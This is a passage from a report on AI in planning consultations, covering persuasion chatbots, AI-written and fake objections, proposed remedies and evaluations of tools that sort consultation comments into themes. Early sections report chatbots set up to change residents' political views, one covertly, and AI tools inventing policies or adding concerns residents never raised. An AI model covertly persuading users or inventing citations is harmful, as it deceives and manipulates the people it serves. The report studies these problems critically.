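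The paper that came closest to a planning dispute is Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In the first of its two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed denser housing and zoning reform with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The second study covered other political questions. Across both studies, people who had received no warning moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale toward the chatbot's position.

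Some of that movement would have happened anyway. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and because the chatbot argued against whatever position a person started from, this shift would look like persuasion. The test of a warning is more reliable because the researchers chose at random who saw it. The warning, a short notice shown before the chat, said that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. It cut the change in opinion by about half and had no clear effect on people's general trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

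A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less persuasion. A chatbot covertly tried to influence its users' political views during ordinary use. The effect was weak partly because 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the arguments, as the chatbot couldn't bring up the subject naturally. A council's chatbot would not have that difficulty, since residents come to it to talk about the scheme.

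Making a chatbot less flattering could make it more persuasive. Hausladen and colleagues recommend that chatbots like Gustavo challenge people's views more. But in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced one and 33% for one that always agreed. A council's chatbot may at least shift opinion evenly in both directions if it challenges supporters as hard as opponents, but it can challenge only opponents if its only arguments are the project's talking points.

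None of these studies concerned a real scheme on the participants' own street, where people know and care more and may be harder to persuade. Still, a council that wants its scheme approved has reason to be careful, because even a small shift in opinion could change a close result. It could publish the prompt, show residents a warning like Orchinik and Rand's, and ask an opponent of the scheme to check the pack of facts before launch.

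### When nobody has published the cost

Residents will probably often ask the shopping-street chatbot what the scheme will cost, even if the council's material doesn't say. The six topics in the Lausanne experiment followed the official documents, which emphasised the design and its benefits and gave neither a cost nor a timetable. Yet 36% of participants asked Flo about the cost, and 15% asked how long the work would take. Flo could answer only because the researchers had learned from trial runs that people would ask, and had added the answers to its facts.

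If a council has no figure to add, the chatbot could make one up. It could also make the subtler error of filling the gap with general information, as happened in Ravensthorpe. When a resident there asked how climate change affected the area, the chatbot replied that it had no specific information about Ravensthorpe, then listed the risks for the whole district. It applied them to Ravensthorpe as "a rural area", although it had called it a suburb at the start of the same answer. The shopping-street chatbot could similarly reply that it had no figure and then give the usual cost of such schemes, leaving the resident with a number that nobody at the council had approved.

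The chatbot would do better to tell the resident briefly that the published material gives no cost, that her question will go to the project team, and that the reply will appear on the consultation page. It could then ask whether the cost would affect her opinion and add her answer to her submission. If it told her instead that trees are an investment in the town's future, it would be trying to change her view without informing her.

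The council should put the reply on the page because an answer given in a chat reaches only the person who asked. In the experiment, most participants never asked about the cost and so voted without knowing it. Hausladen and colleagues suggest testing the material and the chatbot on paid outsiders before a consultation opens, so that the council can find and fill such gaps.

The council also has to keep the questions residents ask. One participant asked Flo, "Will taxes be increased to pay for this?" That is a request for information, but probably also a sign of worry about the scheme. If the system saves only what residents say when asked for their opinion, the officer will never see the question.

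## Comments that residents, or impostors, write with AI

Suppose the council behind the invented shopping street receives fluent letters against its scheme from four sources. A woman who finds written English difficult has used a chatbot to explain where her father parks. An angry shopkeeper has sent 200 emails. A motorists' group has given its members a tool that writes a different letter for each of them. Somebody has made up 30 neighbours and sent letters in their names. The woman has done nothing wrong, and the 30 neighbours would be just as fake if their letters had been written without AI. An officer may not be able to tell these cases apart by reading the letters, and might file them all as AI objections.

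*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or reputable outsiders blamed AI for a surge in requests to a public body. One case is comments on English local plans. In 87% of the cases, the cause was text that people could easily produce with a language model and almost always sent in by hand. Requests had become longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases but more numerous in only 60%, so a planning officer may notice that comments are longer before noticing that there are more of them. The researchers left out surges that nobody had publicly blamed on AI, and they warn that their collection can't show how common the problem is or how much of any surge AI caused.

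### A resident with a helper

Two British websites sell help with objecting to planning applications. Objector searches an application for grounds for objection and ranks them by their likely impact. If it finds valid grounds, the user can pay £45 for letters, reports, a video and speeches, according to *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. PlanningObjection.com asks for the council, the application's reference number and any points the customer wants to make, and promises a letter within 24 hours.

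Hannah and Paul George built Objector after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a planned conversion near their home in Kent. They say it gives a voice to people who can't afford a specialist lawyer. The Guildford Society, a civic group, points out in *Planning* that developers have paid for consultants and lawyers for years, while residents have struggled to write in the technical language that planning committees expect.

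That argument is fair, but residents probably need the technical language less than they think. An officer has to consider "an ambulance couldn't get past" whether or not the letter cites a policy. A resident would benefit more from learning which complaints the council may consider. If a chatbot tells her that, she can write a useful letter in her own words.

PlanningObjection.com gives its customers worse advice. Planning officers give a point the same consideration whether one person or dozens raise it, according to *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, but the site tells customers that "the more objections that a council receives, the stronger the case" for refusal. *War of the AI NIMBY bots (I am furious!)* reproduces this sales text. (A "nimby" is someone who opposes building near their own home.)

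The more serious complaint is that some of the letters are wrong. English councils have told the Planning Advisory Service (PAS), a body that supports them, that some AI-written comments contain made-up policies or court cases, according to PAS's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. The Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) also mentions invented appeal decisions. Neither gives an example or a count, so they don't establish how often this happens. A language model can invent a citation because it has learned what citations look like, and readers can't tell a false one from a real one without looking it up.

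Objector's founders say they limit such errors by running two AI systems and comparing the results. This should catch a mistake that only one system makes, but both could misread the same drawing. Someone still has to look up a court case to confirm that it exists, and a customer who paid £45 because she doesn't know planning law may not know where to look.

AI can also add concerns that the resident never had. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes an objector to a scheme for 160 homes who accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT. After getting a first draft, the resident asked whether there was anything else to add. ChatGPT suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the combined effect of other developments, none of which had apparently concerned the resident before.

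If the site does flood, the council should hear about it, even if a chatbot suggested mentioning it. But an officer who reads ten letters about flooding would like to know whether ten people have seen water in the road or a chatbot gave them all the same suggestion.

### Five hundred emails from one person

The comment article *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, which argues for tighter rules, also describes a resident who sent more than 500 emails against one application for new homes in the Midlands. All were apparently written with AI, and they included a 160-page "report", full of errors, on the applicant's 35-page transport statement. The article names neither the council nor the application, so readers can't check the case against the council's files.

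The sender in such a case is a real person with every right to object, but the emails harm everyone else who needs the officer's time, including residents whose letters are waiting to be read. At ten minutes each, 500 emails would take about 83 hours, or more than two working weeks, and the officer can't safely skip any of them because any one might contain a new fact.

In planning appeals, an inspector can order a party who behaves unreasonably to pay the other side's costs. In a recent costs decision in Wiltshire, an inspector had "serious concerns" that an objector had used AI to produce a long statement without declaring it, which the inspector said would be unreasonable. The inspector based these concerns on the statement's unusual layout and phrasing, and on the amount of work it would have taken even an experienced consultant. Those are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that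 the objector used AI.

### Organised campaigns

Campaigns have always helped people to object, which is fine if those people agree with what they sign. The Woodland Trust's *Write an objection* advises supporters to write at most two sides of A4 and to use their own words, because a letter that looks like a template carries less weight.

A campaign becomes deceptive when it hides who is running it, which campaigners call astroturfing, and this doesn't require AI. When the Australian government consulted on vaping reforms, 26% of the submissions from individual users contained text from a template supplied by the tobacco and vaping industry, according to a University of Melbourne study that Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text*. The researchers could find the template because people had copied its sentences. A language model can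 word the same points differently for every sender, so a search for repeated sentences will find much less.

The largest British figure comes from *Drowning in AI tide*, in which Peters reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester in 2025. Peters calls the campaign "confirmed" but does not say who confirmed it or which application it opposed. It is therefore unclear whether 1,588 people agreed to put their names to the letters or the campaign was fraudulent.

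Campaigns have had a reason to send separate letters instead of one joint objection. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Trafford Council (25 019 216)*, a decision on a complaint, a resident argued that an objection from a group with more than 3,000 members should have sent the application to committee. The Ombudsman disagreed because the group had commented as a single body. If half the members had each sent a letter written by a language model, the council would have had more than 1,500 objections to log. Since October 2026, the number of objections alone can no longer send an English application to committee, but RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' magazine, notes that it carries political weight with councillors.

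The best-documented American case shows how such a campaign can work, though it concerns air pollution rather than urban planning. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers 17 million people in the Los Angeles area, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments, which its spokesperson called "an unusually high number" in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", to deliver the comments. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished, public records and agency staff confirmed that CiviClick had generated them.

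The agency then contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. If they remembered correctly, someone had used their names without permission, which is serious even if it happened only three times. The replies can't show what share of the 20,000 comments were fake, because people who find their name on a letter they never wrote may be more likely to reply than people who clicked a button and forgot about it.

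The agency has not definitively concluded that AI wrote the messages, either. Planning Magazine writes that the messages swayed the vote but names no board member who voted differently because of them.

Officials in North Carolina had similar suspicions in 2025 about emails supporting a gas pipeline. Constituents denied sending messages, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026). That article presents the arguments of campaigners who want an investigation in California.

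### Neighbours who don't exist

Heaven, an LGBT nightclub in central London, had to close temporarily in November 2024 after police charged one of its security guards, and Westminster City Council reviewed its licence. The review concerned whether and how the club could operate, not planning permission.

During the review, the council received many complaints from supposed residents, sent from encrypted email addresses, and a petition with more than 2,000 signatures. Heaven's barrister, Kolvin, writes in *False statements in licensing proceedings* that the emails were variants of one another and that AI had "plainly" composed them. The petition included 144 people called Ryan and 128 called Zoe but no foreign names, although the city is one of the most international in the world. The council admitted the emails and the petition as evidence and left the club to investigate them. The licensing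 committee heard evidence on whether the residents existed and whether their complaints were true, then disregarded the complaints, according to *Heaven nightclub*, a note by Kolvin's chambers, 11KBW.

On 16 April 2026 a local businessman pleaded guilty to making false statements in two of the emails. It was the first known conviction for this offence under the Licensing Act 2003. The court gave him a 12-month conditional discharge, so he faces no further punishment unless he reoffends in that time, and ordered him to pay £85 in costs and another £26.

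Townsend (2026) reported in *Westminster resident pleads guilty to falsifying statements in attempt to shutter Heaven* that the prosecution did not mention AI in court. The club's side alleges that AI wrote the emails. That may well be right, but the man's guilty plea doesn't establish it, or show who was behind the other emails or the petition. Murray, in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, misstated both the offence and the type of case by writing that the man had admitted using AI to create fake planning objections. Police are looking into two further cases in which AI may have written false comments.

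If a consultation form has only tick boxes, an impostor needs only a simple program, or bot, to fill it in thousands of times under different names. A language model becomes useful when the form asks for reasons, because it can write different ones for each invented resident.

Councils should be careful about claiming that commenters are fake, though. Critics blamed bots for the opposition in an EU consultation on tobacco tax, and one suggested that the European Commission ignore the results, which would have meant dismissing thousands of people when the critics hadn't shown that any of them was fake. An analysis of the published responses then found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions, according to an opinion piece in The Critic. However, the analysis came from a website that campaigns on the issue, and varied wording is weaker evidence that responses are real now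 that language models can produce it.

### Remedies, and whom they would exclude

Unusually, PAS wrote its guidelines for AI platforms rather than for residents. Councils can adapt them to their own area. The guidelines tell a chatbot to ask for the site address, use only English planning sources, separate facts from opinions, and admit when it can't confirm a policy. The chatbot should also prompt users to delete anything they don't understand and add a footer saying that AI helped. It must not encourage automated mass submissions.

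A chatbot that followed these instructions would write better letters, and nobody would lose the right to comment. But a chatbot can follow them only if it opens the page or the user pastes them in, and someone who wants to send 500 emails will not paste them in. PAS reports no test of how often chatbots comply after reading them.

Two of the PAS recommendations could do some harm. PAS recommends 800 to 1,000 words for a comment on an application, so a resident whose point takes two sentences may end up with two pages. It also tells platforms to leave out personally identifiable information. A chatbot that applies this strictly might remove the sentence about the woman's father and his wheelchair, the part the officer most needs to see.

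Another approach is to make people declare that they used AI. The Planning Inspectorate, which runs appeals and local plan examinations in England, has asked for this since September 2024. People must say which tool they used and what they used it on, and take responsibility for the facts. A planning lawyer at Pinsent Masons wants councils to accept comments on applications only with a declaration. Having to declare AI use would make some people check their letters, but an impostor would not declare anything. Honest residents might worry that planning officers will take them less seriously, and some won't know whether a translation app counts. One reader of *How AI is slowing down the planning system* replied that people draft with AI over several sessions, so they often can't label which passages it wrote.

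A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would go further. It would let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI and make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public". State senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, told Planning Magazine that commenting used to take some effort, which showed officials what people really cared about. He has a point, but the effort also depended on how much free time people had and how well they wrote English. The clarification about "member of the public" seems harmless. Letting agencies ignore AI-generated comments could exclude the woman with the chatbot, depending on how they read "generated", and they would need a reliable way to detect AI text, which is hard to find.

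Word limits are simpler. The head of a body for council lawyers told Peters that many councils are considering them, along with asking residents to explain their complaints aloud. A limit would have stopped the 160-page report, but not the 500 emails. It would also restrict a residents' group that had spent a month counting lorries. A spoken explanation would quickly show whether people understand their own letters, but it would be hard on deaf residents, people who work during office hours, and those who used a chatbot because they can't easily explain themselves in English.

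Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals about access to environmental information, stopped accepting them by email in April 2026. People now have to use a web form or the post. Officials hoped the form would make it easier to find the point of a long AI-written appeal, according to internal messages in TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). One official objected that people could paste AI text into the form, and others worried about access for disabled people and those who aren't "tech savvy". The office still accepts appeals by post and has a member of staff who helps disabled people, and a planning authority that adopts a similar form should offer both.

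The Irish office also charges €50 for each appeal. A fee like that would stop most mass objections to planning applications, but also many comments from people who can't afford it. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had made submitting harder in 14 of the 84 cases they studied, and note that governments can introduce most such measures quickly. Japanese officials, for example, blocked comments by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The researchers warn that such barriers mostly deter poorer people and those less confident online. An IP block could also shut out everyone who uses the same library's computers.

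Identity checks directly address comments from invented people. If each comment is tied to a digital identity, a council can also limit how many each person sends, which Schmitz and colleagues recommend for the most exposed services. Such a check would exclude people without the right documents, and perhaps tenants who fear that their landlord will find out they commented. Accepting only local addresses would also exclude people who hope to move into the new flats. A ballot checks identity well but doesn't collect reasons. Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners* calls it probably the most verified form of public comment. Asking only for a postcode, as one American planner suggests, would put off very few residents, but an impostor can easily look one up.

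Kolvin proposes a narrower check. Officers would look into a comment when there is evidence that it is false, when the contact details are inadequate, or when someone seems to have written it with AI. The first two reasons are sensible, but the third would direct most of the checking at people who use AI because they need help with writing, which Kolvin himself describes as innocent.

Checking a random sample would be fairer. If one comment in 20 came from an invented person, a check of 60 random comments would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance that all 60 came from real people is 0.95^60, or about 5%. This works only if the check gives a clear answer. In California about 170 of 175 people never replied, which didn't prove they were fake. An officer would have to compare names with addresses or knock on some doors, and would investigate further only if the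 sample turned up a problem.

Councils can also reduce the incentive to send many letters by weighing arguments instead of counting letters. Planning officers are already supposed to do this, and it doesn't stop anyone from commenting. But it disadvantages people whose numbers are evidence, such as 300 residents who each say they use a footpath every day. In such cases, the officer needs to know that the residents are real.

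Language models are good at producing arguments, so a planning officer may find that every letter raises flooding, heritage and traffic. She will then learn little about the site from a list of the arguments. She could instead look for details that she can check and that only someone who knows the place is likely to supply. For example, a letter might say that the road flooded last March as far as the door of number 12. She can check that with the people who live there, even if a chatbot corrected the letter's spelling.

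## Sorting comments into themes and counting them

An officer has to sort 3,000 comments to find the one letter about the door of number 12. Analysts usually sort by theme, a label for a point that several people make, such as "too little parking". They read a sample of the comments and list the points that keep coming up. Then they read all the comments, mark the themes in each one (theme mapping), and count how many comments mention each theme.

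The most detailed published tests of a language model for this task concern Consult, which the UK government's Incubator for AI built for ministries. The tests used national consultations on cosmetic procedures, water regulation and disability benefits, none of which concerned planning. A planning authority could get worse results, because letters about a local plan are often longer than the answers in these tests and may refer to policy numbers and particular fields.

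### From free text to a dashboard

*Consult*, an official record that DSIT, the science and technology ministry, published in May 2025, describes how the tool handles each consultation question. At the time, the tool used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

1. The model adds background to the question, so that "Do you agree with proposal 3?" makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each response as for or against the proposal.
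3. It reads the responses in batches, keeping supporters and opponents apart, and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges these lists and rewords the themes neutrally. "Losing the parking will kill trade" might become "effect of parking on trade".
5. Officials read the list with some example responses. They merge, split, reword or add themes until they are willing to approve it.
6. The model returns to every response and records which of the approved themes it contains, with a reason for each choice. A response can have several themes or none.
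7. A dashboard counts the responses under each theme, and officials can open the responses behind each number.

Because the wording is neutral, a count of "effect of parking on trade" includes people on both sides, and an officer needs the for-or-against label to tell them apart. Step 5 matters most for anyone with an unusual point, because if the point isn't on the approved list, the model has no theme to assign it to in step 6, even if it interprets the letter correctly.

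### The F1 score

Nobody has an answer key for theme mapping, so the tests compare the tool's ticks with a reviewer's. Suppose the reviewer marks themes A, B and C on a comment and the tool marks A and B. Precision is the share of the tool's ticks that the reviewer also made, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's ticks that the tool also made, 2 out of 3, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

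F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67 = 0.8

A quicker way to get the same number is to double the shared ticks and divide by all the ticks, 4 ÷ 5. If the tool had also marked a wrong theme, D, the score would fall to 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The evaluators score each response and average the scores, leaving out responses where neither side ticked anything.

F1 gives every theme the same weight. If the themes are trees, traffic and a disabled resident's only parking space, a tool that returns only two of them scores 0.8 whether it misses the parking space or the trees.

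### Tests on three national consultations

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about procedures such as lip fillers. Six officials divided the responses among themselves, then checked and corrected the themes Consult had assigned. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that two groups of experts checked a sample for the water consultation. In the largest test, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions from a consultation on reforming disability benefits.

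| | Cosmetic procedures | Water | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, Consult and reviewers | 0.76 | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.816 |
| F1, reviewers with each other | Not measured | 0.74 | 0.710 |
| Responses that reviewers left unchanged | 60% | | 73% |
| Median time to check a response | 23 seconds | | 19 seconds |

Sorting the water responses took about two hours and cost £240, and the experts spent 22 hours checking.

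The evaluators also asked whether the corrections changed the order of the themes, since an official who writes up "the main issues" relies on the order more than on exact numbers. The UK government announced "nearly identical results" from the Scottish test in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. On the Scottish question that Makinson and colleagues used as an example, Consult put theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277. After the officials' corrections, B was first by 329 to 250. No theme on that question moved more than one place, but on two other questions a theme moved five places, enough to drop out of a list of the top five.

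The benefits test went better. Its 140 more common themes moved half a place in the ranking on average and three places at most. The Incubator for AI left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, because a handful of corrections can move a rare theme many places. That is reasonable for a ranking, but it means the test doesn't cover rare points. In the invented shopping street example, the 60 disabled residents among 1,000 respondents make up 6%, just above the cutoff.

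Reviewers in the benefits test added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, so Consult's counts were mostly too low. The reviewers probably also overlooked some themes that Consult had missed. Nineteen seconds is enough to read a 40-word answer, but it leaves little time to consider whether each of a dozen themes applies, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A two-page objection to a housing scheme would take much longer to review.

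### Points missing from the list

In Scotland, officials and Consult could mark a response "Other" if it made a relevant point that wasn't on the list. The officials used the label 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", because they had found a reason where Consult had recorded none.

Only some of the 793 were points missing from the list of themes, and Consult rarely flagged those. Officials told Makinson and colleagues that they had also used "Other" for generally negative comments, and sometimes because they had overlooked a theme on the list.

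The model first produces a long list of themes, then condenses it. When the officials went back to the "Other" responses, they found that most of the points raised in them had been on the long list. Condensing the list had removed these points, and the officials hadn't put them back. The officials had found approving the themes exhausting. They went through several rounds of documents, at first with only three example responses per theme, and worried that they couldn't change anything later. Afterwards they thought they should have trusted the original themes more.

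In the benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", compared with 14% marked "Other" in Scotland. The lower share probably reflects a real improvement, since policy experts had revised the themes again partway through. But Consult didn't have the "None of the above" option this time, so the test couldn't show whether it had become better at identifying points missing from the list.

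The Incubator for AI concluded that no common theme was missing. But 4.5% is about 190 responses per question, and only reading them would show whether many make the same point. At the same rate, a council with 1,000 submissions would have about 45 leftover responses, which an officer could read in full. Someone would have to identify them first, though, and in the benefits test the reviewers did that by checking each response.

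### Why an edited draft looks like agreement

The Incubator for AI reported that Consult's mapping was closer to the reviewers' mappings than those were to each other. For the water test, the UK government made a claim that sounds stronger, that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

The 83% and 55% figures aren't comparable, because Consult's 83% counts a match with either group, while the groups could match only each other. If "agreed" means ticking exactly the same themes, Consult's average agreement with a single group can be estimated. Consult can have matched both groups only on the 55% of responses where they agreed, so it matched just one group on at least 28% of responses. It matched just one on at most 45%, the share where the groups differed. Counting each of these one-sided matches as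 half gives an average agreement between about 61% and 69%. That is about 6 to 14 points above the groups' 55%, rather than 28.

The benefits scores have a different problem because they come from different phases. The score of 0.710 for agreement between people comes from an early phase, in which two reviewers checked each of 17,000 responses. The score of 0.816 for Consult comes from a later phase, in which one reviewer checked each response in a different set. Between the two phases, experts gave more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes would probably have helped two people agree as well, but nobody measured agreement between people in the later phase.

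Even on the same responses, the comparison would favour Consult, because the reviewers saw Consult's ticks and changed the ones they disagreed with, rather than starting with a blank form.

Suppose Consult maps 100 comments to themes and two officers edit its answers separately, each changing 20. If their changes are a matter of taste and overlap only by chance, both officers leave the same 64 comments alone (80% of 80), both change another 4, and only one of them changes each of the remaining 32. The officers' answers therefore match each other on 64 comments, or 68 if they make identical changes to the 4, while each officer's answers match Consult's on 80. Consult's answers appear to match the officers' better than the officers' match each other, but the figures would be the same if Consult's answers were poor and the officers were in a hurry.

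More generally, if each officer independently leaves a share *p* of the answers unchanged, the two agree on at most *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is always less than *p* when *p* is between a half and one. If *p* is 73%, as in the benefits test, two officers working independently would agree on between 53% and 61% of responses. The reviewers in the early phase agreed on 65%, slightly more than independent editing would produce but less than 73%.

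A draft full of obvious mistakes would do worse. If 10 of each officer's 20 changes correct errors that both officers spot and fix in the same way, and the other 10 are a matter of taste, the officers agree with each other on about 81 comments. Each still agrees with Consult on 80, so Consult no longer has an advantage. The benefits result is some evidence that Consult made few errors that any two reviewers would have corrected in the same way. It doesn't show what the reviewers would have ticked without a draft.

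Consult's advantage disappeared in one part of the benefits test. A campaign website had collected answers to three questions of its own, and two reviewers checked 1,000 answers to each. Consult scored about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. The differences may be due to chance, but all three scores are low. Consult scored 0.86 in the later phase, when only one reviewer checked each answer. A better list of themes probably explains part of the increase, and different reviewers may explain some of it. Without a second reviewer, it's impossible to tell whether agreement between reviewers also improved.

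### What happens without the draft

In a blind test, two officers would assign the same randomly chosen comments to the same approved themes without seeing the tool's answers. The tool would sort those comments as well, and an analyst would compare the officers' answers with each other and with the tool's. Where answers differed, another officer could judge them without knowing which came from the tool.

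A small early test of Consult came close to this. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently from scratch, and a senior colleague supplied the labels they thought were right. DSIT reports that the advisers matched the senior colleague's themes 70–73% of the time and Consult matched them 62% of the time. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. They also skipped or misplaced 29 of their 1,200 answers, which Consult didn't do.

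CAT, a similar tool that the Department for Transport built with the Alan Turing Institute, has had a much larger blind test. CAT runs the model several times on each response and keeps a theme only if most of the runs chose it. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), it scored an F1 of 0.75 on 11 questions that people had mapped without seeing its answers, and 0.93 on seven other questions where researchers edited its answers. The questions differed, so editing may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

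The ministry also measured how closely the tool agreed with people, and people with each other, on the same responses. It used kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

| | Responses | People with each other | CAT with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten questions compared | 8,598 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| National transport strategy, researchers working blind | 50 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
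| Survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, researchers editing CAT's answers | 50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The top row seems to support the claim that a tool can agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other, and here the people hadn't seen its answers, except on the Kharkiv question. But nearly all of those responses came from a research exercise that used paid online workers, who had some training but weren't officials who knew the policy. When two of the ministry's own researchers worked blind, they agreed with each other clearly better than CAT agreed with them. When researchers edited CAT's answers, CAT agreed with them better than they agreed with each other. Both of these comparisons used only fifty responses, so they are weak evidence, but a council's officers are more like the researchers than the online workers.

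CAT can probably map themes about as well as a trained person who doesn't know the subject, but we don't yet know whether it can match a colleague who does. A newer model may do better, but when two people map themes differently, no tool can match both perfectly.

CAT's mistakes in the blind test also differed from those reviewers found in Consult. It ticked about 90% of the themes people had ticked, but about 29% of its ticks were ones people hadn't made. Researchers in the live trials complained that it sometimes read "too much between the lines". CAT might therefore report higher counts than Consult on the same comments.

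The Department for Transport also tested how well CAT draws up the list of themes, which the F1 scores for mapping don't measure. In a blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, or 75%. When officials edited its list, the figure was 90%. Another language model did the matching. Half of the themes CAT proposed in the blind test matched none of the people's themes. These could be real points that people had overlooked, points they thought too minor to list, or inventions, and the evaluation doesn't show how many were of each kind.

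For this reason, the ministry has officials read a random sample of responses before they approve the list. In its worked example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses. Reading 120 responses then gives about a 95% chance of seeing every theme. A point that only 1% of people make has about a 30% chance (0.99^120) of not appearing in the sample. CAT also searches for rare but useful points, which the ministry calls "golden insights". Officials kept most of those CAT suggested, but the ministry reports no blind test of how many it missed.

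Consult does not seem to have had as thorough an evaluation since. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page archived in September 2026, still presents the Scottish figures as the tool's results. According to the Government Digital Service, ministries have used Consult in 38 live consultations, and there is a waiting list. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for government-wide release. The government said in 2025 that officials would soon stop reviewing every response by hand in major consultations. If people assigned a few hundred responses to themes at the start of each consultation, without seeing the tool's output, the comparison would show whether ending that review was safe for the subject.

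### Whether some people's comments fare worse

A tool can score well on average and still do badly with one group. In the benefits consultation, people could say whether they were disabled, so the Incubator for AI compared the groups. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for people who said they were disabled, 0.815 for those who said they weren't, and 0.808 for those who preferred not to say. Reviewers marked "None of the above" on 4.4% of responses from each of the first two groups and 5.8% of those from the third.

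That is reassuring, because if the tool regularly misread disabled people's answers, the themes it assigned to them would probably have needed more corrections. But the test can't detect a theme that is too broad. If officials approve one theme called "parking" for the shopping street, Consult will correctly assign it to comments from both the shopkeepers and the disabled residents, and all of those comments will score 1.

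The Department for Transport compared 3,612 blind-mapped responses by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no difference large enough to matter. Scores were only about 0.01 lower for the 129 people whose main language wasn't English, despite the worry that a model might misread imperfect English. However, they were all paid participants on a research website, and probably wrote better English than some residents who write to a council. Only 11 participants were 70 or older, an age group that planning officers often hear from.

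### What a count can mean

Even a perfect count describes only the people who replied. Of the 50,114 responses to the water consultation, 1,605 came through the official website, 164 came by email or post, and the other 96% came through four campaigns by pressure groups (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The campaign responses came from people who cared enough to respond, but the percentages in the count depend heavily on which groups ran a campaign and what they asked their supporters.

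The Independent Water Commission (2025), for example, reported in its interim summary that 46% of answers about who should set priorities for the water system mentioned the UK and Welsh governments. It also reported that 13,268 of the 14,756 answers to that question came from a single joint campaign. If the campaign had left out the question, the result would have depended on the other 1,488 answers. The commission deserves credit for publishing the numbers by source, and a council could easily do the same.

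A percentage is also hard to interpret without its denominator. Among people who chose "other" as their first priority for the water system, 361 explained their answer, and "nationalisation" was the top theme at 19%. That is about 69 people, or 4% of the 1,616 who answered the main question.

The order of the themes also depends on how officials define them. Suppose 210 comments mention parking on the shopping street and 180 mention the trees, so parking comes first. If an official splits parking into customer parking, with 150 comments, and disabled parking, with 60, the trees come first even though the comments are the same. Scottish officials made a similar split for good reasons, replacing a theme for all legally protected characteristics with a separate theme for each.

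The Department for Transport accepts that a theme's share of the responses isn't its share of the public, and advises officials to write "a dominant view" instead of "47% of respondents". Yet CAT puts a margin of uncertainty around each percentage, so readers could easily mistake the result for an opinion poll. It calculates the margin by drawing random samples from the responses 1,000 times and measuring how much the percentage varies. This method suits a random sample of the public, but people choose whether to reply to a consultation, so the margin doesn't account for residents who didn't reply. It also leaves out the tool's mapping errors.

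The list of comments under a theme is probably more useful to planning officers than the number beside it, since they are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting letters. The dashboard can gather the comments about disabled parking in seconds if they have their own theme. If the only relevant theme is "parking", an officer would have to open all 210 comments to find them.

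## Writing summaries of what residents said

An officer may open all 210 comments about parking, but a councillor with one evening to prepare will probably read a few pages about the whole consultation. Whoever writes those pages has to choose which points to include, how to word them and which to put first. Drawing up themes involves similar choices, but the dashboard then shows a number beside every theme officials have approved, while a prose summary can leave out a point and still read smoothly.

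Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the joint planning service of Cambridge City and South Cambridgeshire councils, consulted on a draft local plan in December 2025 and January 2026. It published both counts and prose summaries of the comments. Its *Consultation Statement* (2026) counts the comments on each policy. A proposed new settlement at Grange Farm drew 1,202 comments from 356 respondents. Of these comments, 806 objected, 54 were in support and the rest were neither. *Consultation Statement Appendix 4* (2026) begins its summary of comments on the plan's opening summary with "A number of comments offered broad support for the draft plan", without saying how many.

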